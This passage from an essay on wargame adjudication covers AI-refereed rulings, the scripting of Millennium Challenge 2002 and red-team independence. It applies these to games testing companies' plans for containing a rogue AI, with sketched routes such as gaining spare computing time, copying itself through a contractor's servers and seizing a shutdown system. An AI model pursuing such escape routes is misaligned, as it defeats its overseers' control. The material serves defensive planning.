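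Players should also be able to challenge a ruling, as an example from Rubel shows. The Naval War College once used a computer model, the Rand Strategic Assessment System, to assess moves in a large game for students. The blue team's air commanders kept complaining about the results, and the staff eventually found that the program rated the team's aircraft as only 25 per cent effective at night, a figure that dated from before night-vision goggles and infrared imaging. Other parts of the model had been updated since then, and Rubel worried about what decisions people had based on the old figure in the meantime.

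In slides on adjudication, Mouat (2025) warns that some players conclude a game is bad because they lost. To filter appeals, a white cell can require the player to name the wrong assumption and accept the same correction when it helps the other team. If the appeal succeeds, the white cell may be able to return to the disputed ruling and resume play with a different result. But according to opanalytics.ca, games run on computers are often hard to reset, and a player who did badly by being aggressive may turn cautious the second time.

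### The case for free adjudication

Better tables would still contain only what their designers knew, and the night-flying error survived because it was part of a rigid system that few people could inspect. Players also learn to exploit fixed rules. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who found a winning strategy in a computer game called NAVTAG that would have been useless at sea. He kept his radars off until the program switched from two-minute to thirty-second turns. He knew the switch meant that missiles were on their way, so he turned the radars on and shot the missiles down.

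To write a fixed table, somebody must already understand the situation well enough to list what can happen. Turnitsa says the main strength of free adjudication is that it can handle situations a game's rules do not foresee, but admits that it is slow and open to bias. Suppose the red team drops the plan for a new account and has the programmer ask her employer for spare computing time. The table has rows for identity checks and payment reviews, but this plan involves neither. A rigid umpire must refuse the order or force it into a row where it doesn't belong. A free umpire can ask how companies hand out spare computing time, and the game may uncover a weakness that nobody had thought to include in a table. Free adjudication also lets an inventive blue team try defenses that the table doesn't cover.

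Jeremy Sepinsky, CNA's lead wargame designer, said at the 2022 forum that nobody knows the numbers that would go into a model of an exploratory topic. He also thinks greater precision would add little, because the biggest source of error in a wargame is that players cannot predict their own future decisions.

The precision a ruling needs depends on the game's purpose. Philip Dupree of the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told the same forum that games meant to discover problems or explore ideas need only plausible outcomes. Games that compare one weapon with another need accurate tables, because a wrong number could reverse the result. When his laboratory needs firm quantities, it usually refers the question to specialists in simulation or experiment. A white cell looking for takeover routes that nobody has considered therefore has good reason to rule freely and record its reasoning.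 To show that stricter identity checks would halve the AI's chance of getting an account, it needs measurements of how often those checks work, which referees can't supply from experience alone.

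## How much does the choice of referee change the result?

Wargamers have mostly argued about adjudication from experience. Daniel Epstein, founder of The Long Game Project, a Melbourne consultancy that designs wargames, ran an experiment in *Thumb on the scale* (2026). He took 378 actions from nine games in one of the consultancy's exercises, kept every dice roll the same, and had different referees rule on the actions again. He found no earlier study that had compared adjudication methods while holding everything else constant.

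His referees were AI models, mainly Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results may not hold for human umpires. But some human umpires already use AI. In August 2026, War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, described a teaching wargame that the faculty adjudicate with help from a language model.

### One action under two referees

The games are about AI agents that broke into another company's servers in July 2026, and what investigators could prove afterwards about the agents' intentions. Each game has seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents, and lasts six turns, each representing a month. The game has three versions, each with its own standard of evidence, and Epstein used three sets of dice rolls for each. The players follow a fixed script, so they never react to a ruling.

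Each action comes with the player's own estimate of its odds and a list of pros and cons. The referee sets a difficulty and a modifier, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. Under the rigid method, a formula turns the player's odds into the difficulty:

difficulty = (100 − stated percentage) ÷ 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number

A player who claims a 60 per cent chance of success gets a difficulty of 9, because a roll of a 20-sided die is 9 or higher 60 per cent of the time. The modifier is the number of pros minus the number of cons, up to three either way, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

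In Epstein's example, the player claims 60 per cent, the modifier is 2 and the die shows 10. The total of 12 beats the difficulty of 9, so the action succeeds. Gemini, ruling freely on the same action and roll, set the difficulty at 12 and added no modifier, so the action failed.

Neither ruling is absurd. The rulebook gave the action a 70 per cent chance, with success on a roll of 7 or more, and Gemini gave it 45 per cent, which required a 12 or more. The outcomes would differ only on a roll of 7 to 11, five of the die's twenty faces. Epstein's main measure counts changed outcomes, so it misses many cases in which two referees assign different odds.

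His rigid rule is also unusual because it sets the odds from the player's own estimate, while a military table uses data that do not depend on what the player says. A referee who follows this rulebook closely is therefore relying on the player's opinion. A red team that claimed a 95 per cent chance of success for every action would get a difficulty of 2 each time.

Epstein kept the script fixed instead of replaying whole games. If a ruling changes on the second turn, live players will probably choose different actions on the third, and by the fifth nobody can tell which differences came from the referee. A fixed script avoids that problem, but it leaves out how one changed ruling can affect the rest of the game.

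### The noise floor

An AI referee may rule differently when it sees the same action again. Epstein measured this by having Opus and Gemini rule on the same actions again about six weeks after the first run. He uses "noise floor" to mean the share of outcomes that changed.

| Referee | Semi-rigid adjudication | Free adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

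Epstein expected the semi-rigid referees to be steadier because they start from the rulebook's difficulty instead of setting their own. The interesting result is the size of the gap, about 13 percentage points for Opus and 7 for Gemini. Neither model changed more outcomes under the semi-rigid method in any of the nine games. The referee had the same information under both methods, so the difference comes from whether it sets the difficulty itself or starts from the rulebook's.

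Giving a semi-rigid referee the rulebook's difficulty as a starting number seems to make its rulings steadier, even when it moves away from that number. Gemini more or less copied the rulebook, keeping its difficulty in 93 per cent of rulings. Opus kept it in only 16 per cent, yet was the steadier of the two.

Under free adjudication, replacing Opus with Gemini as referee changed 17.5 per cent of outcomes. If the two models differed only by noise, they would still disagree about 14.7 per cent of the time, the average of their noise floors. That leaves only 2.8 percentage points for the change of model. The equivalent figure under the semi-rigid method is 3.3 points. Nine games are too few to show that either gap is more than chance, especially because much of the script repeats from game to game.

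This much noise would matter a great deal in a takeover scenario, where several rulings all have to favour the AI. Suppose a scenario depends on five rulings, and each independently has a 15 per cent chance of changing on a second run. The chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. If each had a 3 per cent chance, the figure would be about 14 per cent.

A referee can be consistent and still be biased. For example, a referee that let the AI succeed at everything would have a noise floor of zero. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, points out that every copy of a language model has the same biases, so running the game again does not average them out.

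### Similar totals, different winners

Epstein also tried estimative probability, with a panel of four models from four developers. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279.

Checking the panel for bias by its success rate can miss important differences, because a game's story depends on which actions succeed. The rate moved from 72 to 74 per cent, and someone who checked only that would probably have looked no further. But two referees would have the same total and produce different games if one let the AI steal a password and blocked a regulator's press statement, and the other did the reverse.

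On average, all the referees rated the players' chances higher than the players did. The players' own estimates averaged 58.5 per cent. The rulebook, which adds a bonus when pros outnumber cons, gave them 74 per cent, and the AI referees' averages ranged from 67 to 77 per cent. Either the players were too modest or the referees were too lenient. Epstein can't say which, because the exercise has no correct answers to compare the rulings with. For the same reason, none of his results show that one method is more accurate than another.

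### How many rulings a finding rests on

Epstein traced each of the original exercise's four published findings back to the rulings that produced it. He calls a ruling load-bearing if it contributed to a finding, even if reversing that ruling alone would change nothing.

| Finding | Load-bearing rulings | Games with this result, as published | Range across all AI referees and repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
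| The actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
| The laboratory lets outside investigators see a phase of the incident it had withheld | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators admit that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

The first finding depends on a resource that builds up over the game until it crosses a threshold. Since 190 rulings contribute to it, a referee can change many of them without affecting the result, unless the changes all push the total in the same direction and it is already near the threshold. The finding held in all nine games on every referee's first run. The only exception came when Gemini repeated its free rulings, and the finding held in eight games.

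The finding about the next generation of agents depends on one action succeeding, so only 15 rulings across the nine games affect it. Four of the six AI set-ups that Epstein tried raised the published count of six games, the other two left it unchanged, and the panel raised it to nine. But the count changed on every repeat, and in three of the four it went down, so part of the AI referees' apparent tendency to judge the new agents more likely to carry on the old work was noise.

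Epstein advises counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about how good the referee is. He offers this as a hypothesis, since it rests on only four findings and one of them doesn't fit very well. The finding with 11 rulings should have been the most fragile, but it moved by only one game, probably because the count ignores how close each ruling came to going the other way. An action that rolls a 19 will succeed under almost any referee, while one that just reaches its difficulty may not. Recording that margin with each ruling would make the count more useful.

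Takeover scenarios tend to resemble the fragile kind of finding, since a single failed step can end them.

### The panel's disagreement

Epstein's AI panel departed from the rulebook's outcome about as often when its members' estimates were close together as when they were far apart. He had predicted more changes where the spread was wide, because he expected a wide spread to mark doubtful rulings. The panel changed the outcome in 9.1 per cent of cases where the spread was narrow, 10.9 per cent where it was moderate and 10.5 per cent where it was wide. The correlation between spread and changed outcomes was 0.02.

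The panel's members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 56 per cent.

This failure concerns only whether the spread predicted disagreement with the rulebook. Epstein ran the panel once, so nobody knows whether the spread would predict which rulings the panel would reverse if it ran again. Human experts may also be more willing than AI panelists to admit doubt. Still, a white cell that uses an AI panel has no evidence yet that agreement among the panel's members makes a ruling safe.

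Even the arithmetic for combining the panel's rulings made a difference. Epstein's first version took separate medians of the four difficulties and the four modifiers. On one action, a member set the difficulty at 17 with a modifier of 9, and another set it at 11 with a modifier of 3. Both rulings give the action a 65 per cent chance, because both need a roll of at least 8. Epstein switched to the median of the odds, which changed the panel's difficulty on 307 of the 378 actions.

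### Evidence on human referees

There is very little comparable evidence about people. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a set of slides from the UK's defence research laboratory, warns that adjudicators in matrix games can judge similar actions very differently, sometimes within a single game, but it gives no figures. In response to this problem, the laboratory designed a game called Contested, in which a booklet sets the chance of success and the possible effects of each action before play. There appears to be no published study in which human umpires ruled twice on the same wargame actions.

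The closest measurements come from other fields. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but they disagreed about 203, or 23 per cent. Rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Epstein's games show the same pattern of similar totals but different winners. In 24 cases each committee was unanimous and the two still reached opposite decisions, so agreement within a human panel doesn't guarantee that a second panel would reach the same decision either.

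Legal sentencing varies even more, although judges have more options than accept or reject. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes a study by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett of Poland's judicial exam, in which several hundred candidates spend six hours on the same case file. Their careers depend on the result, so they have good reason to read it carefully. For one offender, 54 per cent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. At those rates, two candidates picked at random would choose different types of punishment about 60 per cent of the time.

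Both studies compare different people, so they resemble replacing Opus with Gemini more than running Opus twice. A noise floor is harder to measure for humans, because an umpire who remembers the first ruling will probably repeat it. As a first step, Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of his actions without seeing the AI referees' decisions. That would give some idea of whether the AI referees are too lenient, at least by those two experts' standards.

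### The adjudication statement

Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes results that depend on a referee should add an adjudication statement. It would describe the method and how far the referee may depart from the rules, identify the referee in full, and give the text of the rules. It would also report how often a different referee disagrees, how much of the final score depends on the referee's judgement, what any human check found, the number of rulings behind each conclusion, and the noise floor.

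He wrote this mainly for tests in which one AI grades another's work, but he has not shown that his results carry over from games to grading. He did not record the exact versions of the models or the settings that control how random their answers are, and no human has checked the rulings. He was also testing his own company's software, and the company could profit if more people adopt these methods. But he offers the logs and scripts to anyone who asks, so others can check his counts.

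Most of the statement would also suit a human white cell. A white cell that keeps a good log can count the rulings that the result depends on. It cannot easily measure its own noise floor, but it can have a second adjudicator redo those rulings without seeing the originals, and publish both sets.

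## What keeps a red team independent?

A second referee can catch a bad ruling, but that helps little if the organisation whose plan is being tested can overrule every referee and tell the red team how to play. US Joint Forces Command did both in Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week exercise that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a secret report by the retired Marine general who commanded the red team, describes how it happened. He finished the report three days before the exercise ended. The Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for it and then released only part, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a group that campaigns for access to government records.

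### The promise of free play

U.S. Joint Forces Command wanted to test rapid decisive operations, a theory of how the United States could win a war in weeks instead of months. The theory relied on two other ideas. Operational net assessment pooled intelligence from many agencies and arranged it as causes and effects, so that a commander could see how a strike on one part of the enemy's system would affect the rest. Effects-based operations combined military force with diplomatic, financial and other pressure, with each action chosen for its effect on the enemy. The command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report* also lists a standing joint headquarters among the concepts under test, meaning a team of specialists in place before a war began, ready to help run it.

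The designers set the game in 2007. Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of a Gulf country that resembled Iran or Iraq. He had 90 people, against a blue team of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Gary Luck, a retired Army general, led the white cell.

Van Riper already had reason to distrust the organisers. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials, describes an exercise the year before in which the white cell told Van Riper that US forces had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. The blue commander had never known where they were, but the white cell assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. When Van Riper complained, he got a promise that the next one would be "a free play and honest exercise". Shortly before Millennium Challenge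 began, General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters that the red team "has the ability to win here".

### The first strike

Blue opened with an ultimatum of eight demands, the last of which was surrender. Van Riper knew that Red's leaders could not accept it. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of striking threats first, so he decided to attack as soon as the American carrier group came within range. Blue could intercept radio and telephone calls, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights. Red then fired missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives rammed the fleet. Van Riper recalled that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

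Sources disagree about how many ships Red sank. Zenko gives 19, including the carrier. Jones, the journalist who requested Van Riper's report, gives the same figure in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. According to OODA Loop, a website that summarised a trade newsletter's coverage, Van Riper attacked a fleet of only 16 ships. Part of the disagreement may come from what people counted. In a table in Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage to each ship, distinguishing ships that were destroyed from those that were merely out of action. The white cell ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

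Red succeeded partly because of faults in the simulation. Kernan explained two of them at a Pentagon briefing that September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real ships in the exercise had to stay in training lanes close to the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match. This put the simulated fleet in view of Red's shore, when it would normally have stayed over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems after they began attacking civilian traffic.

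Van Riper's report describes an attempt to correct for a related fault. The staff discovered that some of Blue's missiles had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, so the naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile from his assessment. This saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The correction was fair because it rested on a fault that anyone could check and applied a stated rule to every hit. But it didn't address the fleet's position, and neither Kernan nor his colleague at the briefing mentioned rerunning the attack with the ships over the horizon. So nobody knows how many ships a properly placed fleet would have lost.

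Blue's staff also failed to anticipate the attack despite having intelligence on Red's preparations, and this finding depends much less on the ship count. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, told the same briefing that operational net assessment was supposed to let Blue "see all, know all" and had "obviously" failed. He could see both sides' moves and watched the staff miss the coming attack, although he thought Bell himself had sensed it. Van Riper quotes Blue's own assessment, in an intelligence summary dated 15 July, that Red was training to hit a major American ship with air-launched and surface-launched weapons at almost the same moment.

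### How the white cell reached a Blue victory

Luck telephoned Kernan and said Van Riper had "slimed" the ships. Kernan had paratroopers waiting at Fort Bragg and Marines off San Diego for a landing central to the exercise, and the C-17 transport aircraft they needed were available for only 36 hours. He told the white cell to refloat the fleet.

According to Van Riper, the white cell arrived at four lost ships by working backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF stands for joint task force), not by examining the damage again. He adds that the gap between the models' calculations and the white cell's rulings persisted for the rest of the exercise and affected land and air forces too.

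The rules for fighting at night also kept changing. Blue did not have enough staff to play around the clock, so the white cell first barred Red from starting any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. except in response to Blue. It revised the rule on 28 and 29 July. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, but the 29 July message, which Van Riper reproduces, allowed Blue but not Red to start a fight on land. Van Riper thought the changes had distracted his staff only a little, and asked that nobody use the night fighting to judge the concepts.

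Van Riper considered the loss of his command very serious. On 29 July the exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith, began sending operational orders straight to Red's chief of staff, George Utter. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), a blog post that reprints much of the original *Army Times* story, explains that Utter, a retired colonel, was in no position to refuse because he worked full-time for Joint Forces Command, where Smith was his boss. That morning Van Riper discovered that Utter had gathered the staff and given them instructions that differed from his own. Van Riper stepped down as commander to spare Utter the conflict, and stayed on as an adviser.

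Once Van Riper was no longer commanding Red, the white cell adjusted Red's forces to prepare for the landing. One message set out a two-phase plan. In the first phase, Red would switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. If that did not clear a path for the aircraft, the second phase was to "turn 'em off". Zenko adds that the white cell also forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft.

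Red had chemical weapons, and the organisers gave at least three reasons for not letting it use them. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use the nerve agent sarin if Blue invaded the mainland. Smith refused because this did not suit the character of the general Van Riper was playing, and Van Riper replied that his character description clearly allowed it. Utter, by then acting as commander, asked again on 1 August. This time the organisers objected that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. In September Kernan told reporters that real commanders would have waited for the chemicals to clear, but the exercise could not, because it had the aircraft for only 36 hours. Kernan's reason is the best of the three, and the white cell could have given it to Red before play began.

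By 5 August Blue was planning an assault on four disputed islands and could not assemble enough force to overcome Red's defenders. The white cell told the red team to script a surrender on two of them. Van Riper offered three possible explanations. The designers might have made Red too strong, operational net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or the models might have left Red with more troops than it should have had by then. Two of these would excuse Blue, but the white cell removed the problem instead of investigating it, so no one could tell from the game which explanation was right.

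Blue's sensors could not find Red's commander either, although the red team entered his location in the simulation from 1 August. From 5 August the staff scripted his movements daily, until a special forces raid killed him on 9 August, as scheduled.

### Restarting the game and counting the result

Refloating the fleet was defensible. Congress had required the command to combine live forces with simulation, and the troops had given up their normal training to be there. Kernan could hardly have sent thousands of soldiers home on the fourth or fifth day because their ships had been sunk in a simulation. Jones quotes Zenko's view that the command was entitled to refloat the fleet if it needed it to run such a large exercise.

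But the need to train soldiers doesn't show what Red's missiles would have done. The order to refloat the ships fails every test of a fair correction if the purpose is to judge whether rapid decisive operations would work. The command could have recorded the first strike as the result of the experiment, treated everything afterwards as training, and run the simulated war again later with the ships in their proper places. Kernan himself said that a simulation can be stopped, reset and run again, and that he would prefer to test concepts that way. A second run would have needed more staff time, when the command was already short of staff at night and some of them were preparing for a real war. The shortage is a good reason for leaving the experiment without a result, but it doesn't justify using the scripted result instead.

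According to Zenko, the officials did use it, and they told the press that all eleven major concepts had been validated. Kernan's deputy, Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, denied that anyone had "cooked" the books, and General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he absolutely believed the game was not rigged. Kernan insisted that the command had not preconceived anything.

The command's 752-page final report, which became public about a decade later, contradicts them. It says that the red team's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory. Yet its summary calls the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", and Jones notes that it describes the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

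Kernan was more careful in his September briefing than these denials suggest. He said the command was putting forward only two of its four main concepts for approval. The other two, effects-based operations and operational net assessment, needed more work, and the red team had given them the most trouble. He still predicted that effects-based operations would become the way the nation fought.

Some of the other findings did not depend on who won. Kernan was pleased with a communications system that let Bell stay in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from a C-17 in flight, losing contact for only about fifteen minutes. Scripting the enemy's defeat does little to invalidate that test, unless a real enemy would have jammed the signal. Van Riper allowed that the exercise might have helped develop some procedures, though his team had not been able to observe the technical and procedural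 initiatives. He objected to treating the exercise as evidence that Blue's concepts could defeat an enemy who adapts.

The worst case in his report concerns a planned raid on a terrorist group. At a review on 1 August, Bell presented the plan as proof that operational net assessment could identify a small target worth more than a large attack, but a cell of special operations staff within the white cell had supplied the information directly. The organisers later "reversed-engineered" the plan to connect it to the assessment's database. In September, Cash told reporters about a commander who had decided, based on the assessment, to go after two individuals instead of launching a conventional attack. He was probably describing the same operation. If so, he was crediting the database with information that the white cell had fed to Blue, whether or not he knew it.

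### Who appoints the red team, and what it can see

A year after the exercise, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Pentagon's red teams. The board's report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), judged the department's use of them mixed at best, but recommended more of them because America's new adversaries were hard for intelligence agencies to study. The board also wanted the most senior levels of the military to issue a guide to best practice, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. The board's conditions for success included independence with accountability, careful selection of staff, and plenty of contact between the red and blue teams. It also warned against bringing in a red team too early or too late.

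Independence starts with who appoints and pays the red team. To his credit, Kernan chose Van Riper because he was controversial. But the man who carried out Van Riper's orders depended on the command for his job, so having a fearless commander was not enough. The analysts who judge the result can be just as vulnerable. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) recall that independent analysts had studied the concepts in smaller trials and advised scrapping them. They write that the command then got rid of those analysts and had its own people produce more favorable answers. Anderson belonged to the exercise's red team and Dilegge to another Pentagon red team that supported it, so they are not neutral witnesses, but their account fits Van Riper's experience in 2001.

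A company that wants to test its plan for containing a rogue AI will struggle to keep its red team independent, because its own engineers understand its systems best and a team without any of them may miss the most dangerous routes around the plan. The company could lend engineers to the red team while an outside body pays the team's leader, sets the team's fee before play and decides whether to hire the team again. During the game, nobody on the red team should take orders from a manager whose safeguards they are trying to break.

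A red team also needs the right information, but not all of it. In Millennium Challenge, the organisers removed Van Riper's computer connections to Blue's data and filtered Blue's true positions out of his displays. This made sense because a real opponent would not have had that information. But the white cell failed to keep Red's secrets from Blue when it put Blue's senior mentor in charge of where Red kept its chemical weapons.

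Red also lacked some information that it should have had. Van Riper criticised Blue for making almost no attempt to influence Red's soldiers or the public. After play ended, white cell staff told him that Blue had produced a good deal of material for this purpose, but for some reason it had never reached him. The white cell was therefore responsible for part of what he criticised. A self-described former member of the command's staff, commenting on the Fabius Maximus blog, said the organisers also kept Van Riper out of the daily discussions between Bell and the senior advisers. If so, the analysts who recorded those discussions got a much fuller account of each day from Blue than from Red.

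In a takeover game, the red team should know what the AI could plausibly know. If the AI can read a company's security manual, the red team should have the manual, but not the blue team's notes from that morning. The red team should also be told the result of each of its actions and the reasons for it, except where the AI could not find out.

### Freedom of action, appeals and dissent

Cash argued that Van Riper had misunderstood his job. A red team, in Cash's sense, attacks an idea from the day someone starts writing it down, while an opposing force plays the enemy under conditions the organisers set. Cash had run the Army's National Training Center, where the opposing force's commander can think freely but must act within limits, because his task is to give the visiting unit the practice it needs.

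The distinction is reasonable, but Kernan had told the public that Red could win, and a concept for defeating an adaptive enemy has to be tested against an enemy who can adapt. Kernan later said he wished he had not used the words "free play". He also complained that Van Riper paid attention only to Red's side of the exercise and did not know all the limits on aircraft and shipping.

The organizers could have put those limits in writing before the first day, for example as "The landing will take place during these 36 hours whatever Red does, and nobody will use its outcome to judge the concepts." A red team that is told this much can exploit the schedule. Kernan suspected Van Riper of doing so with the chemical weapons, because he "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". But if the landing doesn't count as evidence, Red gains little by wrecking it.

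The same kind of rule would work for a takeover game that has to continue so that guests can take part. Suppose ministers are due to practise an emergency shutdown in the afternoon, but the blue team manages to contain the AI before lunch. The white cell can release the AI so that the ministers get their practice, provided it records the morning as a win for the blue team. If the AI instead takes control of the shutdown system before lunch, the white cell can restore the system, provided it records the morning as a win for the red team.

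A red team needs to be able to appeal rulings to someone who isn't responsible for the plan under test. Van Riper took his complaint to Kernan, who was responsible for the concepts and had ordered the refloating. Kernan told him, "You are playing out of character." An outside judge could have asked to see the character description and settled at least that argument in a few minutes. The judge might well have upheld the ban on chemical weapons because of the aircraft, but the white cell would have had to commit to a reason instead of finding a new one each time Red asked.

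Finally, the red team needs the right to publish its dissent. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior officers and never received any feedback. He also e-mailed colleagues because he feared the command would again put out a press release with his name on it "validating a concept that had failed". He wrote in the e-mail, quoted in Slate, that the game "simply became a scripted exercise". Somebody immediately leaked the e-mail to the *Army Times*. Without that leak, the public might have heard only the officials' version until the final report came out.

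Kernan told reporters that Van Riper himself had classified the report as secret, and some of it described how to get past American defences. Van Riper told Jones that, with the redactions it eventually made, the Pentagon "could have declassified it the next day". A report on a takeover game may raise a similar problem if it describes a real weakness in a company's security. The parties can agree before play that the red team's dissent will appear alongside the official findings by a fixed date, and that someone outside the company will decide what to remove. The red team should also be able to take its name off a conclusion it rejects.

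### Red teams that assume too much

A red team with all these protections can still produce a worthless victory by giving itself capabilities it has not justified. Two anonymous commenters on the Fabius Maximus blog accuse Van Riper of this. One alleges that he added units Red did not have and moved others instantly into missile range. The other says he claimed to have hidden four anti-ship missiles on a fishing boat that would have sunk under their weight. The blog's author asked both for documents, but neither supplied any. Their accusations also conflict with Van Riper's report that Red had to support in detail every capability it wanted and met a high standard of proof.

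Still, the fishing boat is a good example of what a white cell should check. The white cell can look up the weight of the missiles and the load the boat can carry, and if the missiles are too heavy, Red does not get to fire them. In Millennium Challenge such checks seem to have been stricter for Red than for Blue. Van Riper calculated that Blue fired 117 interceptors against his ballistic missiles, when at most 50 would have existed even if they had arrived a year ahead of schedule. Blue also had an airborne laser that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007.

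A red team can benefit from an unearned advantage without having asked for it. Faults in the naval simulation put the fleet next to the shore and left its defences off, through no action of Van Riper's. A red team that discovers such an advantage should report it, even in the middle of a winning attack, and the white cell should work out how much of the result depends on it.

Zenko describes Van Riper as a prominent sceptic of the military theories behind the exercise, who expected the Pentagon to use them in Iraq and set out to win outright to expose their weaknesses. That motive suited him to finding a hole in the plan. But most real enemies would not be trying to discredit those theories, so his success is better evidence that a surprise attack could work than that one was likely.

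The easiest way for a red team to give the AI unjustified power in a takeover game is to claim that it has found an unknown software flaw. Suppose the red team announces that this flaw lets the AI enter the cloud company's billing system. Such flaws exist, and players cannot be expected to discover a real one in an afternoon. But the red team should have to describe what the flaw allows, how long the AI needed to find it, and what evidence suggests that a system with its abilities could have done so. If the evidence is weak, the white cell can let play continue and record the result as conditional on the AI having found the flaw. It should ask for the same kind of evidence when the blue team announces that a new monitoring tool has caught the intrusion.

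### Do red teams improve decisions?

The evidence from Millennium Challenge comes mostly from people who took part. Bell, who lost his fleet, told Zenko that the exercise was a "eureka" moment. He became one of the Army's strongest supporters of red teams, and estimates that he had at least 20 set up in his later commands. In January 2008, after five Iranian patrol boats confronted American warships in the Strait of Hormuz, officers acknowledged that they were studying the 2002 game again, according to a news report quoted on the Fabius Maximus blog.

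The exercise's effect on senior officials is harder to find. Jones reports that Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, asked Kernan what lessons from it they should apply to Iraq. Zenko concludes that Rumsfeld and other senior officials were unable or unwilling to hear the bad news. He still considers the exercise highly useful, because so many people learned from the controversy what was wrong with the theories.

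None of these examples measures how much a red team or game improved decisions. Bell's count of red teams shows that he valued them, but he might have decided equally well without them, and it is hard to know what an officer who ignored a game's lesson would have done with a better game. The Japanese staff who changed their approach to Pearl Harbor after a bad result in a September 1941 game are a clearer case, because there are plans from before and after the game. A company that tests its response to a rogue AI could produce the same evidence with little effort by writing down its plan before the red team attacks it and publishing the changes made afterward.

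## What does analysis after the game add?

A red team can break a plan without anyone learning why it broke, so after play ends, wargamers hold an after-action review, a structured examination of what happened and why. A thorough review has four stages: an immediate debrief, a reconstruction of decisions and rulings from the logs, a comparison of the players' reasons, and a written report. At each stage, analysts may find an ad hoc fix that nobody noticed during play.

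### From the debrief to the report

Suppose the AI in a takeover game has rented servers through a contractor. The briefing pack tells both teams that the cloud company finishes any account review within one day. Blue asks for a review on Monday. If the company finishes on Tuesday, it will close the account and the game will end early, so the umpire rules that the review takes three days. By Thursday the AI has copied itself elsewhere. Blue complains about the company, but nobody checks the umpire's ruling against the briefing pack.

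The debrief, which wargamers also call a hot wash, takes place while everyone is still in the room. Before anyone starts drawing lessons, a facilitator could catch the change by asking each team what it had expected to happen and when. Red might admit that it had expected to lose the account on Tuesday.

But people leave the same game with different lessons, as Becca Wasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. Players may also still be caught up in the contest when it ends. Alme and Hvidsten (2022), who interviewed students and professionals about educational wargames, warn that players learn less if they don't switch from experiencing the game to reflecting on it. Bennerstedt and Sjöblom (2026) reviewed studies of educational wargaming and found that the studies paid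 too little attention to how to run a good debrief.

An analyst with a log doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. She can compare each order with the rule that applied and the ruling that followed, and she would soon see that the briefing pack gave the company one day to act while the umpire gave it three. If she also found that the same company closed one of Blue's decoy accounts within a day of Red reporting it, she would know that the umpire had stretched the rule only when doing so saved the AI.

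The umpire may still have had a good reason, such as a backlog at the company. To check, the analyst compares the umpire's explanation with the notes the umpire wrote during the game. If the note reads "keep Red alive for the afternoon", the backlog is an ad hoc fix that the umpire thought of later. If the players' notes show that Blue decided not to freeze the account because it trusted the one-day rule, the ruling both delayed the review by two days and made a reasonable decision look careless.

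Whoever writes the report can also add an explanation that the game doesn't support. A draft might conclude that cloud companies are too slow to contain an AI, and explain that they are usually short of staff, although no player mentioned staffing and the white cell had no data on it. If the writer has to list the decisions and rulings behind each finding, a reviewer can see that this one depends on a single ruling that contradicted the briefing pack.

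None of this works if the white cell writes down only results. A usable log needs:

- each order as the players wrote it, and what they knew at the time
- the rule, table or estimate behind each ruling, with any dice roll
- the umpire's reason, written before the next turn
- the players' reasons and expectations, written before they learn the result
- every change to the rules or scenario, with its date and who made it.

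### Games that appear valid and mislead

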